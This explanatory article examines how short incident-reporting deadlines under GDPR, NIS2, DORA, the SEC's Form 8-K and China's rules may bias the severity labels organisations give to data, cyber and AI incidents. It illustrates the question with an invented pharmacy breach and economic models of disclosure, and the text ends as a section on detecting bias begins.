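# Do short reporting deadlines lead organisations to understate the severity of AI incidents?

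## How does a judgement of severity set off a legal reporting deadline?

Incident reporting laws require organisations to tell a public authority, and in some cases the public, when something goes seriously wrong in their systems. The best established laws cover leaks of personal data and cyberattacks, and newer ones in the EU and some US states cover failures of AI systems. Most of these laws set deadlines of hours or days. An authority that hears early can warn other targets, help contain the damage and check that victims are told.

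Most of these laws require an organisation to report only incidents that are serious enough, and the organisation itself makes the first judgement of severity. It does so early, with few facts, and knowing the consequences of a high rating. A short deadline might lead it to rate an incident as less serious, so that no report is due. It might instead lead a cautious organisation to rate the incident as more serious, because it reports whatever it cannot rule out. Or the deadline might only make the judgement less accurate. The effect depends a good deal on how the deadline starts, and the laws on breaches and cyberattacks differ on this.

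### One breach from first alert to final report

In this invented example, an online pharmacy in the EU has 400,000 customers. At 09:00 on a Monday, its monitoring software flags an internal account that copied an unusual amount of data overnight. The on-call engineer consults the severity rubric, the company's written criteria for grading incidents from level 4 (minor) to level 1 (critical). The account runs large exports most weeks, so she picks level 4 and opens a ticket. She knows how much data was copied, but not who copied it.

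At 14:00 she finds that the login came from a network that nobody at the company uses. She raises the ticket to level 3, "suspected intrusion", which brings in the security team. The lawyers see a ticket only once it reaches level 2, "customer data probably exposed". The logs show that about two gigabytes of data left the network but not which tables it came from, so the security team spends the evening arguing about whether customer data was probably exposed.

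On Tuesday at 11:00 the team finds a file containing customers' names and addresses that the attacker left behind. The ticket goes to level 2. The company's privacy lawyer first reads it 26 hours after the alert, and has to work out how the leak could harm the customers. On Friday morning she sends a first report to the data protection authority. In it she estimates that between 5,000 and 400,000 people are affected and describes the exposure of prescriptions as under investigation.

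A week later, an outside forensic firm establishes that the attacker took the records of 31,000 customers, 9,000 of which list prescriptions. The pharmacy moves the incident to level 1, updates the authority and writes to the customers. In its final report some weeks later, it traces the intrusion to a contractor's stolen password.

So the company chose a severity level four times. The engineer's choices on Monday decided how soon a lawyer would look at the case, and she had less information than anyone who handled it after her.

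### Labels, thresholds and triggers

The severity label is the level of seriousness an organisation assigns to an incident. Changing it later, in either direction, is a reclassification. The law sets a separate reporting threshold, which is the level of harm or risk at which a report is required. The pharmacy's levels 1 to 4 are its own and appear in no statute, but they affect whether the case reaches the person who applies the legal test.

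The trigger is the event that starts the legal deadline. It can be the moment the organisation learns of the incident (an awareness trigger) or the organisation's own decision that the incident meets the threshold (a determination trigger).

Underclassification means giving an incident a lower severity label than the evidence available at the time supports. The level 4 label given on Monday at 09:00 turned out to be badly wrong, but it fitted what the engineer could see, so it was an honest early error. If the record of the strange login had been open on her screen and she had closed the ticket without reading it, that would have been careless underclassification. If the security lead had read the customer file on Tuesday and kept the ticket at level 3 to avoid involving the lawyer, that would have been deliberate.

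All of these cases appear in the company's records as a low label followed by a higher one. Telling them apart requires a dated log of what staff knew at each point, so a count of upward reclassifications can't serve as a count of underclassified incidents. The distinction also matters legally, because the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law (published on EUR-Lex), requires authorities to consider intent or negligence when they choose a sanction. They must always treat failing to notify a significant incident, or supplying "false or grossly inaccurate information", as a serious infringement.

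Overreporting, the opposite failing, means reporting incidents that turn out to fall below the threshold. It takes up the authority's time, and a law can make the consequences for the reporting organisation light or heavy.

### Four ways to avoid a report

An organisation that would rather not report, or that simply does not try very hard, can end up without a report in four ways.

- It can choose a low label. The pharmacy has the facts and grades them below the threshold, on the argument that most people's addresses are easy to find anyway.
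- It can delay the label. The ticket stays "under assessment" until the forensic firm is done. Where the deadline runs from a decision, putting off the decision puts off the deadline.
- It can fail to investigate. Nobody opens the logs, so nobody learns that customer data left the building. An outsider will find this one hard to detect, because it leaves no false statement on file.
- It can draw the incident's boundaries narrowly. If the attacker came in on three nights through three accounts, the company can open three tickets, each of them small.

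A study that looks only at severity labels will detect low labels but miss the other routes. Each of the laws below closes some of these routes and leaves others fairly open.

### GDPR: 72 hours from awareness

Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach. It must do so promptly and, if it can, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If it notifies the authority later, it must explain the delay. The controller is exempt only if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk to the rights and freedoms of ...".

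When the deadline starts therefore depends on what "aware" means. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, says in Guidelines 9/2022 that a controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate for a short period, during which it does not count as aware. The Board expects the investigation to begin as soon as possible and, in most cases, to finish soon after the first alert.

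This means the pharmacy became aware at 11:00 on Tuesday, when the team found the customer file, and its deadline is 11:00 on Friday. On Monday afternoon the team knew there was an intruder but did not yet know that any personal data had been compromised. An authority might disagree and say that a competent team would have found the file by Monday evening.

The controller judges severity after the deadline has started. The Board wants it to assess the risk to individuals during the 72 hours and classify it as no risk, risk or high risk. The controller must report a risk to the authority and, if the risk is high, also tell the people concerned. It doesn't have to report if a risk is unlikely, but taking longer to judge severity doesn't extend the deadline. A controller that cannot tell whether there is a risk has not shown that a risk is unlikely, so it must notify the authority.

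The severity of a breach depends partly on what the data are for. The Board contrasts a hospital that loses access to critical patient data, which may force it to cancel operations and put lives at risk, with a media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours because of a power cut. The hospital probably has to report the breach, while the media company probably doesn't. Encryption can also affect whether a breach must be reported. If a thief takes well-encrypted data, the controller may not need to notify anyone as long as the key is safe and there is a backup. If the key later turns out to be compromised, the controller must reassess the risk and revise its original judgement, even though that judgement was honest.

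The first report to the authority does not have to be complete. Article 33 allows approximate numbers of people and records, and it lets the controller send information in phases if some is not yet available. The Board calls phased notification a safe way to comply when the extent of a breach is unknown, and asks the controller to say in the first report that more will follow. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that proves not to be a breach. In one of the Board's examples, a company reports a lost USB key, finds it misfiled on its own premises and asks the authority to amend the record.

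Failing to investigate does not necessarily excuse a controller from reporting. The Board's guidelines require controllers to act on any initial alert, and a controller that does not act in time, when a breach did occur, may have failed to notify under Article 33. The controller must also document breaches that it does not report, and the authority may ask to see those records. The Board is more flexible about grouping breaches. Strictly, each breach is reportable by itself, but a controller may combine several in one notification if they concern the same type of data, breached in the same way, within a relatively short time. This rule is meant to reduce paperwork and does not stop a company from splitting one intrusion into three parts and judging each of them harmless.

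A processor, meaning a firm that handles data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay and must not wait to assess the risk first. In principle, the controller becomes aware of the breach only when the processor tells it. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for the processor to do this, so a slow processor can delay the start of the controller's 72 hours by days.

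Article 33 still applies unchanged, but the EU is working on a revision whose changes would include extending the deadline to 96 hours. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* described negotiations between the EU institutions as the next step. In early November, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported that no obligation had changed yet.

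### NIS2: an early warning within 24 hours

The NIS2 Directive, which works through national laws, covers "essential" and "important" entities, including cloud providers, data centres, telecoms networks and online marketplaces. Article 23 (EUR-Lex text) sets out the reporting stages. An entity must send an early warning to the national incident response team or the competent authority within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and an incident notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. A final report is due within one month of that notification. If the incident is still ongoing at that point, the entity sends a progress report, then the final report within one month of handling the incident.

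The early warning only has to state, where applicable, whether the entity suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could have effects across borders. The first assessment of severity and impact is not due until the 72-hour notification. This looks like a sensible answer to the pharmacy's problem on Monday night, because the authority learns that something is wrong before anyone has to say how bad it is.

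The 24 hours run from when the entity becomes aware of a *significant* incident, so someone has to judge severity before the deadline can start. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the entity, or considerable damage to others. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds detail for cloud providers, marketplaces and other digital firms. According to one of its recitals, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, the firm assesses a suspicious event in a timely manner, works out its nature and severity, and counts as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred.

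Like NIS2, the GDPR starts its reporting deadline when an organisation becomes aware, and the wording of the two tests is nearly the same. But the GDPR deadline starts once the controller knows that someone has compromised personal data, and the controller assesses the seriousness afterwards, whereas the NIS2 deadline starts only once the entity knows that an incident has happened and that it is serious. Hesitating over severity therefore delays the NIS2 deadline but not the GDPR one, and the only check on this delay is the requirement that the assessment be timely.

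However, the words "capable of causing" mean that an entity cannot wait for damage to appear. An intruder who can read a whole customer database is capable of causing considerable damage, whatever he turns out to have taken. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, goes further in its guide to the process, under which an entity can send the early warning when it cannot yet define the impact and the incident may turn out not to be significant. Under the directive, the mere act of notifying must not increase the entity's liability.

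The Commission has set numerical thresholds for digital firms, which Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* reproduces. One criterion is an actual or possible direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €4 million, the threshold is €200,000. Such figures leave a firm less room to interpret "severe" in its own favour, but it still has to estimate a loss that has mostly not happened yet.

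The same regulation addresses incidents whose boundaries are drawn narrowly. Under its Article 4, in Springlex's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024), incidents that are not significant individually can count collectively as one significant incident, so several small tickets may together be reportable.

The 24-hour and 72-hour reporting stages were still in the text on EUR-Lex in September 2026. The package that would amend the GDPR also covers cyber incident reporting, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported in October that the member states had agreed only on a negotiating position.

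### DORA: four hours from classification

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers, investment firms, crypto-asset providers and other financial firms must classify incidents in their computer systems as major or not major. This classification has legal force because only major incidents require a report. The form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) shows which factors go into the decision, with fields for the critical services affected, the clients and transactions hit, data losses, geographical spread, downtime, reputational impact and economic impact.

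The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the time limits. A firm must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. This first deadline combines a determination trigger with an awareness trigger, apparently so that a firm cannot postpone its report indefinitely by not classifying the incident. The firm must then submit an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

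Suppose that a bank, instead of the pharmacy, became aware of the incident on Monday at 14:00, with the strange login. If it classifies the incident as major on Tuesday at 11:00, the four hours would run until 15:00, but the report is due by 14:00 because the 24-hour limit comes first. Under Article 5(2), a firm that classifies an incident as major after those 24 hours has four hours from the classification to report. If the bank does not classify the incident until Wednesday at 10:00, its report is therefore due that day at 14:00, a day after the 24-hour limit, and the bank has missed no deadline in Article 5.

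The outer limit therefore applies only to firms that classify the incident on the first day. The exception is reasonable because some incidents look minor for a week, and a rule that made every late discovery a violation would punish honest errors. But Article 5 sets no deadline for classification, and the most obvious gap in this regime is that a firm can postpone its report by delaying that step.

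The form is a partial remedy because the firm must enter both the date and time it detected the incident and the date and time it classified the incident as major. A supervisor who sees two days between them can ask what happened in the meantime.

DORA allows for incomplete facts about as much as the GDPR does. Under the Commission's reporting rules, firms must give estimates in the first and intermediate reports where they lack accurate data, and the form has them state whether certain figures are actual or estimated. A firm that concludes after further assessment that the incident never met the criteria reclassifies it as non-major on the same form. Firms file an aggregated report for recurring small incidents that together meet the conditions for a major one. Firms that cannot meet a deadline must tell the authority before it passes and explain why. Some firms may wait until noon on the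 next working day if a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, but banks, trading venues and central counterparties may not do so for the first two reports. EUR-Lex marked both regulations as in force in the summer of 2026.

### Form 8-K: four business days from a finding of materiality

The US rule for listed companies serves investors and works differently. In 2023 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), adopted a cybersecurity disclosure rule that added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which companies use to tell the market about important events between regular reports. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days after determining that it is material. Under securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.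 The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its impact, or reasonably likely impact, on the company.

This is a pure determination trigger. The four days are counted from the company's finding that the incident is material, regardless of when it discovered the incident. The company must make that finding "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, but no fixed number of days defines that phrase.

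If the pharmacy had been an American company listed in New York, its managers might have waited for the forensic firm's findings on the second Friday and judged the incident material the following Monday. The filing would then have been due that Friday, 18 days after the first alert, whereas the first report under the GDPR went out on day four. Whether the managers waited unreasonably long is open to argument. They could say that they didn't know until the forensic report arrived whether 5,000 addresses or 9,000 prescriptions had leaked, and that the difference matters to investors.

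The test also measures an incident's importance to investors rather than the harm to victims. A leak of 9,000 patients' prescriptions may be grave for those patients and still make no difference to a very large company's share price. Finding such an incident immaterial is therefore not necessarily underclassification, and it is a mistake for studies to treat every breach missing from Item 1.05 as hidden.

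A company may file a Form 8-K before it has all the required information. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), the company must determine the missing information without unreasonable delay, and must amend the form within four business days after it does so or after the information becomes available. The European reports go to an authority, but a Form 8-K is public from the day the company files it, so shareholders can see if the company overestimated the damage.

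On 10 April 2026, five trade associations of banks and securities firms urged the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly (freewritings.law, 2026). SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked for the same relief for foreign companies listed in the US, which furnish similar disclosures on Form 6-K. Item 1.05 was in force when the associations wrote, and no repeal has been reported since.

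### China: one hour or four

China sets far shorter deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued its National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. The measures grade incidents on four levels and require operators to report those graded "relatively major" or above. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) explains that operators of critical information infrastructure must report these incidents within one hour, and other network operators within four.

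Authorities also face deadlines when an incident is at one of the two highest levels, "major" or "particularly major". A department that receives a report from a critical infrastructure operator has 30 minutes to inform the national level, and a provincial office that receives one from another operator has one hour. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025) describes stricter rules, with one hour for all network operators and 30 minutes for the most critical events. Mayer Brown's account is probably more reliable because it specifies who reports to whom at each step.

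A one-hour deadline leaves almost no time for a considered judgement, and the measures partly replace judgement with fixed thresholds. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives a leak of more than one million citizens' personal information as an example of the reporting threshold. According to CADE, a leak of over 100 million records is in the top severity level. Some kinds of data raise the level automatically. According to the Mondaq version of Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect*, a leak of what Chinese law calls "important data" makes an incident at least "relatively major", and the loss or theft of "core data" makes it at least "major".

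A fixed threshold is easy to apply when even the worst case falls below it. The pharmacy has 400,000 customers, so its engineer could tell on Monday morning that the incident was below the one-million threshold on headcount, whatever the attacker took. If a pharmacy with five million customers had two gigabytes of data missing, its staff could not tell in the first hours. Their estimate would run from a few thousand people to all five million, and the severity label would depend on whether they reported the bottom, middle or top of that range.

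### The EU and US rules side by side

| Rule | What starts the deadline | Reporting threshold | First report due | Who judges severity, and when | May the first report be incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33 | Awareness of a personal data breach | Any breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | The controller, after the deadline has started | Yes, with the rest in phases |
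| NIS2 Article 23 | Awareness of a significant incident | Actual or possible severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for the early warning, 72 hours for the notification | The entity, before the deadline starts | Yes; the first severity assessment is due at 72 hours |
| DORA | Classification as major, with a second limit from awareness | A major incident under the classification criteria | 4 hours from classification and at most 24 from awareness; after a late classification, only the 4 hours apply | The financial firm, with no fixed time for classifying | Yes, with estimates |
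| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company's finding that the incident is material | Importance to a reasonable investor | Four business days | The company, without unreasonable delay after discovery | Yes, with an amendment within four business days of the missing facts |

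## Why would a short deadline push the first severity label down, or up?

The pharmacy's engineer and its lawyer both had to judge the incident before they knew what the attacker had taken. People in their position can err by keeping quiet about something serious or by reporting something trivial. Their choice depends largely on which mistake would have worse consequences for them.

### A cost model of the first report

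Suppose an organisation has an incident that may or may not meet the reporting threshold. Reporting it costs R in lawyers' fees, staff time, answering the authority's questions and perhaps lost business. If the organisation stays silent and the incident was reportable, someone discovers the omission with probability q, and the organisation then pays F in fines and damages. If the incident was below the threshold, staying silent costs nothing.

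Let p be the organisation's own estimate of the probability that the incident is reportable. Silence then costs p × q × F on average, so reporting is the cheaper choice when

p > R / (qF)

The cut-off, which is the fraction on the right, does not depend on the deadline. The deadline matters because an organisation that must decide on day 3 whether to report has to use the estimate it has then. That decision usually settles the severity label too, because an organisation that records an incident as serious but does not report it creates evidence against itself.

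Suppose that 100 of 1,000 incidents are reportable, but nothing distinguishes them in the first days, so p is 10% for each of the 1,000. Let F be €2 million and q be 0.25, so that silence about a reportable incident costs €500,000 on average. A forensic test is ready on day 5. It flags 80% of the reportable incidents (80) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (90). A flagged incident therefore has a 47% chance (80 in 170) of being reportable. Of the 830 incidents that the test clears, 20 are reportable, or 2.4%.

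If a report costs €200,000, the cut-off is 40%. Before the test, each incident has only a 10% chance of being reportable, so an organisation with a three-day deadline reports nothing and misses all 100 reportable incidents. If it can wait for the test, it reports the 170 flagged incidents and misses 20 reportable ones. If a report costs only €20,000, the cut-off falls to 4%. The organisation then files 1,000 reports under the three-day deadline, 900 of them unneeded, but still files 170 if it can wait.

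| Cost of a report | Cut-off | Decision by day 3 | Decision on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | 40% | No reports, 100 reportable incidents missed | 170 reports, 90 of them unneeded, 20 missed |
| €20,000 | 4% | 1,000 reports, 900 of them unneeded, none missed | 170 reports, 90 of them unneeded, 20 missed |

In this model, a deadline can push reporting either way. It makes the organisation act on its starting assumption, which leads to many reports if a report costs less than €50,000, the point where the cut-off equals 10%, and to silence if it costs more. The deadline matters only if a report costs between roughly €12,000 and €235,000. Below that range, the organisation reports even the incidents that the test has cleared, and above it, the organisation doesn't report even the flagged ones, so the test result makes no difference.

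Nobody in the model is dishonest. The organisation that reports nothing correctly believes that each incident is probably minor. If its labels record the most likely outcome, they fit the evidence and it hasn't underclassified anything, even though it has left 100 reportable incidents unreported. This may still be illegal, since the GDPR's exemption doesn't widen when reports are burdensome. The model describes what would benefit an organisation, which can differ from what the law allows.

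Both organisations would prefer more time to decide because they would pay less. Over the 1,000 incidents, the one with expensive reports pays €50 million in expected penalties if it decides on day 3, and €44 million in reports and penalties if it decides on day 5. The one with cheap reports pays €20 million on day 3 and €13.4 million on day 5. Under a determination trigger, either can make this saving by delaying its determination until the test is ready.

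Under an awareness trigger, waiting makes the report late. Suppose lateness costs the organisation with expensive reports an extra sum for each incident that proves reportable. If the sum is below €75,000, the organisation waits for the test and then reports the flagged incidents late. If the sum is higher, an organisation that has missed the deadline does better not to report. A severe penalty for late reports can therefore reduce their number by discouraging organisations from reporting at all.

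### What the model leaves out

In the model, the first decision is final. In practice, an organisation can usually amend or withdraw a report, so a mistaken one has milder consequences, and an organisation that stayed silent can still report later. Schaefer (2022) models managers who may revise an initial decision not to disclose after information leaks out. Managers who care about the long-term share price are less exposed to the market's reaction to a leak, because they can respond by revising. The threat of leaks therefore puts less pressure on them to disclose at the start than it puts on managers who care about the short-term price. Similarly, an organisation that expects to be able to correct its report may be more willing to start with a low label.

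The model also treats the organisation as one person with one budget, so it leaves out individual liability. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) cites lawyers who warn that an internal audit can expose officers, directors and even employees to criminal charges. Fear of such charges could move a label in either direction. A security chief who fears prosecution for concealment will want to report at a much lower probability than the company would choose, while one who fears that the report will be used against him will want to hold it back.

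Real incidents also differ in p and q on day 1. A ransom note on every screen raises p close to 100% within minutes, so a three-day deadline is no harder to meet than a five-day one. A breach that hits a million customers has a higher q than one that hits fifty, because it is more likely to come out. The deadline therefore affects the severity label most when an incident is ambiguous and outsiders are unlikely to notice it.

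The most important omission is that the organisation can influence both p and q by choosing how hard to investigate. Economists have studied that choice for decades, mostly in sales.

### Silence that passes for ignorance

If buyers know that a seller has information about the quality of his goods, they take silence as a bad sign. A seller with middling news therefore does better to disclose it, and eventually only the seller with the worst news stays silent. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nevertheless withhold information whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings.

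*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) restates an earlier explanation: a seller with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news, because outsiders can't be sure the seller knows anything. Suppose that half of all sellers have information, and that 30% of those find it bad enough to withhold. Of 100 sellers, 50 are then silent because they know nothing and 15 because they are hiding something. A buyer who hears nothing should put the chance that the seller knows nothing at 50 in 65, or 77%.

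The same arithmetic suggests that a firm hiding a serious security breach is harder to spot on day 3 than on day 30. Suppose only 20% of firms know by day 3 how bad their breach is, and 30% of those stay quiet. Then 93% of the silent firms really don't know. If 90% know after a month and the same share of them stay quiet, the figure falls to 27%. A short deadline therefore puts some downward pressure on the first severity label, at least where nobody asks again later.

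Heavier penalties for withholding information don't necessarily increase disclosure. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller caught withholding information pays damages in proportion to what the buyer overpaid, and over a wide range of cases larger damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller is caught will pay more when he is silent, which makes silence more attractive. The published version, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), reports that a higher chance of being caught has the same effect.

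This result depends on who receives the money. It may apply to shareholders who can sue over a missing Form 8-K, although Dye notes that investors in such cases usually recover only part of their loss. A GDPR fine goes to the state, so it doesn't raise the price customers will pay a silent company. The result also holds only if expected damages are smaller than the overpayment. If they are larger, a seller who takes them into account will want to disclose the bad news.

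### Reasons not to find out

A duty to disclose can give a firm a reason not to investigate, since a firm that knows nothing has nothing to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) compares two rules for a manufacturer that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the manufacturer can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one, so doing the research carries fairly little risk. If disclosure is mandatory, it must publish either result, so research is worth less to it and it does less. Consumers then see everything the firm knows, but the firm knows less. Either rule can be better for society.

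*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) was more favourable to mandatory disclosure by sellers than Polinsky and Shavell's later work. Polinsky and Shavell attribute the difference to the earlier model's assumption that sellers capture the whole gain from a sale, which gives them the right incentive to investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020) also weakens the 1994 result, because owners often know more than buyers about their assets even before investigating. In that case, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can be more efficient.

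All of these models concern information that a firm gathers before a sale. A firm with an intruder in its network also wants to investigate so it can remove the intruder. Its incentive to stay ignorant is probably weaker than a manufacturer's, but it still exists. The pharmacy's team needed to know which account the attacker used so they could lock it, but they could do that without knowing whether the stolen tables listed prescriptions, the fact that mattered most for the severity label.

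Pfaff and Sanchirico's model fits incidents better because investigations in it leave traces that the regulator can find. They open with the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, which discovered during its own costly environmental review that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review.

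Their argument works whenever investigating raises the chance of being caught. Suppose a plant causes €1 million of harm, which it could prevent for €600,000 if it knew the cause. The regulator has a 50% chance of finding the harm if the plant has investigated and a 20% chance if it hasn't, and the fine is €2 million. A plant that has investigated expects to pay €1 million in fines, so it fixes the problem for €600,000. A plant that hasn't investigated expects to pay only €400,000. Investigating and then fixing the problem would cost it €200,000 more, plus the cost of the investigation, so it doesn't investigate, although society would gain €400,000 if it did.

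The incentive is worse still if the harm isn't worth repairing, because investigating it then only raises the firm's chance of being fined.

None of these models contains a deadline, but a short one could add to the problem under an awareness trigger. Once the team opens a file that reveals an incident, it has 72 hours, or 24, to report it. A manager who can guess what is in the file may prefer to leave it unopened until after the weekend. How often this happens is a separate question, but the GDPR tries to make such delay risky by requiring controllers to act promptly on any alert.

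### Why some firms report everything

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) offers an explanation for the opposite error, using banks in the United States, which must tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering. The government fines a bank if it later proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but not for reporting an innocent customer. The bank is never certain about a transaction, and a short report cannot convey everything it knows.

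A moderate fine for missing a launderer makes the bank monitor its customers and report the suspicious ones. A very high fine makes it report everybody, because even a small chance of missing one is too expensive. Investigators then learn no more than if the bank had reported nobody, so the share of laundering they prosecute falls back to what it would be without fines, while banks still pay for the monitoring and paperwork.

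The model above gives the same result when reporting is little burden. If the authority receives reports of all 1,000 incidents, it learns only that 100 of them matter, which it already knew before reading any.

Takáts found the American record consistent with his theory. In the decade before 2006, fines rose, banks filed more reports, and the number of prosecutions fell, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. Many other things changed for investigators in those years, so this is weak evidence for the mechanism. There is better evidence against it. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections with banks that had none. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase was not confined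 to low-quality reports. Moderate pressure, at least, can increase the number of useful reports as well as useless ones.

Breach reporting is less prone to this than bank reporting, for two reasons. A breached company reports on itself, while a bank reports on its customers, so reporting does the company more harm. The company can also describe in detail in its notification what is still uncertain, which helps the authority decide which notifications to read first.

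Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model the company that informs on itself. The regulator audits a share of firms at random and sanctions those with unreported breaches. A firm that has detected a breach reports it only if the probability of an audit is at least

disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + sanction)

If disclosure costs a fifth as much as the breach and the sanction equals the cost of the breach, the regulator has to audit one firm in six.

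That firm is certain it has something to report. The regulator's task is much harder when a firm is uncertain. In the cost model, with a reporting cost of €200,000 and a penalty of €2 million, an organisation that is certain will report once the chance of discovery passes 10%. If it thinks on day 3 that there is a 10% chance the incident is reportable, even certain discovery would leave it indifferent, so more audits can't fix a first label based on an honest low estimate.

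Another weakness of audits in Laube and Böhme's model is that they reveal unreported breaches but not whether the firm knew about them, so firms are sanctioned whether they concealed a breach or never detected it. Very frequent audits can also lead firms to spend more on security than it is worth. A companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), finds that a reporting duty can lead firms to invest too much in detecting breaches and too little in preventing them.

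That seems to contradict Pfaff and Sanchirico, in whose model firms investigate too little. The models differ in what happens to a firm that doesn't look for problems. If the regulator can find the problem without the firm's help and punishes ignorance as it punishes concealment, firms can't protect themselves by not looking, so they spend more on detection. If the regulator depends on the firm's own files, the firm is better off not looking. A stolen database that turns up for sale online is closer to the first situation, while misbehaviour by an AI system that shows up only in the developer's logs is closer to the second.

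### Motives inside the firm

During an incident, people choose the label without computing R/(qF), and they have their own reasons to go high or low. When facts are scarce, they can more easily act on those reasons. Someone at the pharmacy who wanted the incident labelled minor could have picked the low end of the first estimate without saying anything false.

A lawyer who worries about a fine for late notification will want an early report, while one who expects lawsuits will want as little as possible in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes fear of lawsuits as the stronger concern in cyber insurance, where insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It predicts the same for AI. If that is right, the investigation that would correct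 a low severity label may never produce a document that anyone can act on.

Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to measure. Bitdefender, a security vendor, reports in *The risks and legal implications of failing to disclose a security breach* that 42% of respondents to its own 2023 survey had been asked to keep a breach confidential. Some of those requests may have been proper, since a manager can legitimately ask staff to keep quiet during an investigation, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents took part in a cover-up. *Encouraging organisational information security incident reporting* (Ballreich, Volkamer and colleagues, 2023) found little research of practical use to organisations on what makes employees report the incidents they notice.

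Companies also worry about giving away secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI developer may have to describe how its model works to explain how the model failed, so this fear probably affects AI developers more than pharmacies.

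The first severity label can be too low even when nobody has a motive to understate it. An engineer who has closed fifty alerts this month as false alarms expects the next one to be a false alarm too, and she is usually right. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated monitoring of AI systems produces large numbers of alerts for human operators to sort and validate. It also cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so the absence of an alert is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than an engineer might think. AI also has no standard classification of incidents, so she has little to check her label against.

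Staff are also reluctant to escalate. An engineer who alerts the legal department at night over a false alarm will be criticised the next day, but if she delays reporting a serious incident for a few hours, it may be impossible to establish later who was at fault. She and everyone above her face their own versions of the cost model, each with their own R and F. Suppose that a report needs the agreement of an engineer, a team lead and a security chief, and that each passes on 80% of the reportable incidents that reach them. Only 51% reach the lawyer. Within a month, other evidence would reveal some of the rest, but a deadline of one or three days leaves less time for that.

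*Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, concludes that organisations report late mostly because of structural problems rather than on purpose. Analysts work with system logs and network traffic, but the authority wants to know who was affected and how, so someone has to translate the technical findings into those terms. Small firms lack staff, and few teams have both the technical and legal skills needed to tell whether an incident meets the NIS2 threshold.

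The review's conclusion is plausible, but its sources provide better evidence of a lack of capacity than of a lack of willingness. The review acknowledges that most of what is known about delay comes from incidents that somebody reported. In 2024, organisations reported 30 incidents under the UK's network security regulations, while the National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 that it classed as highly significant. The review treats this as a coverage rate of 34%, but the two counts use different criteria and the regulations cover only certain sectors, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

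### Telling bias from honest error

A dated log can help settle a single case, but a researcher has to look at many labels together to detect a general bias. Four patterns would be informative.

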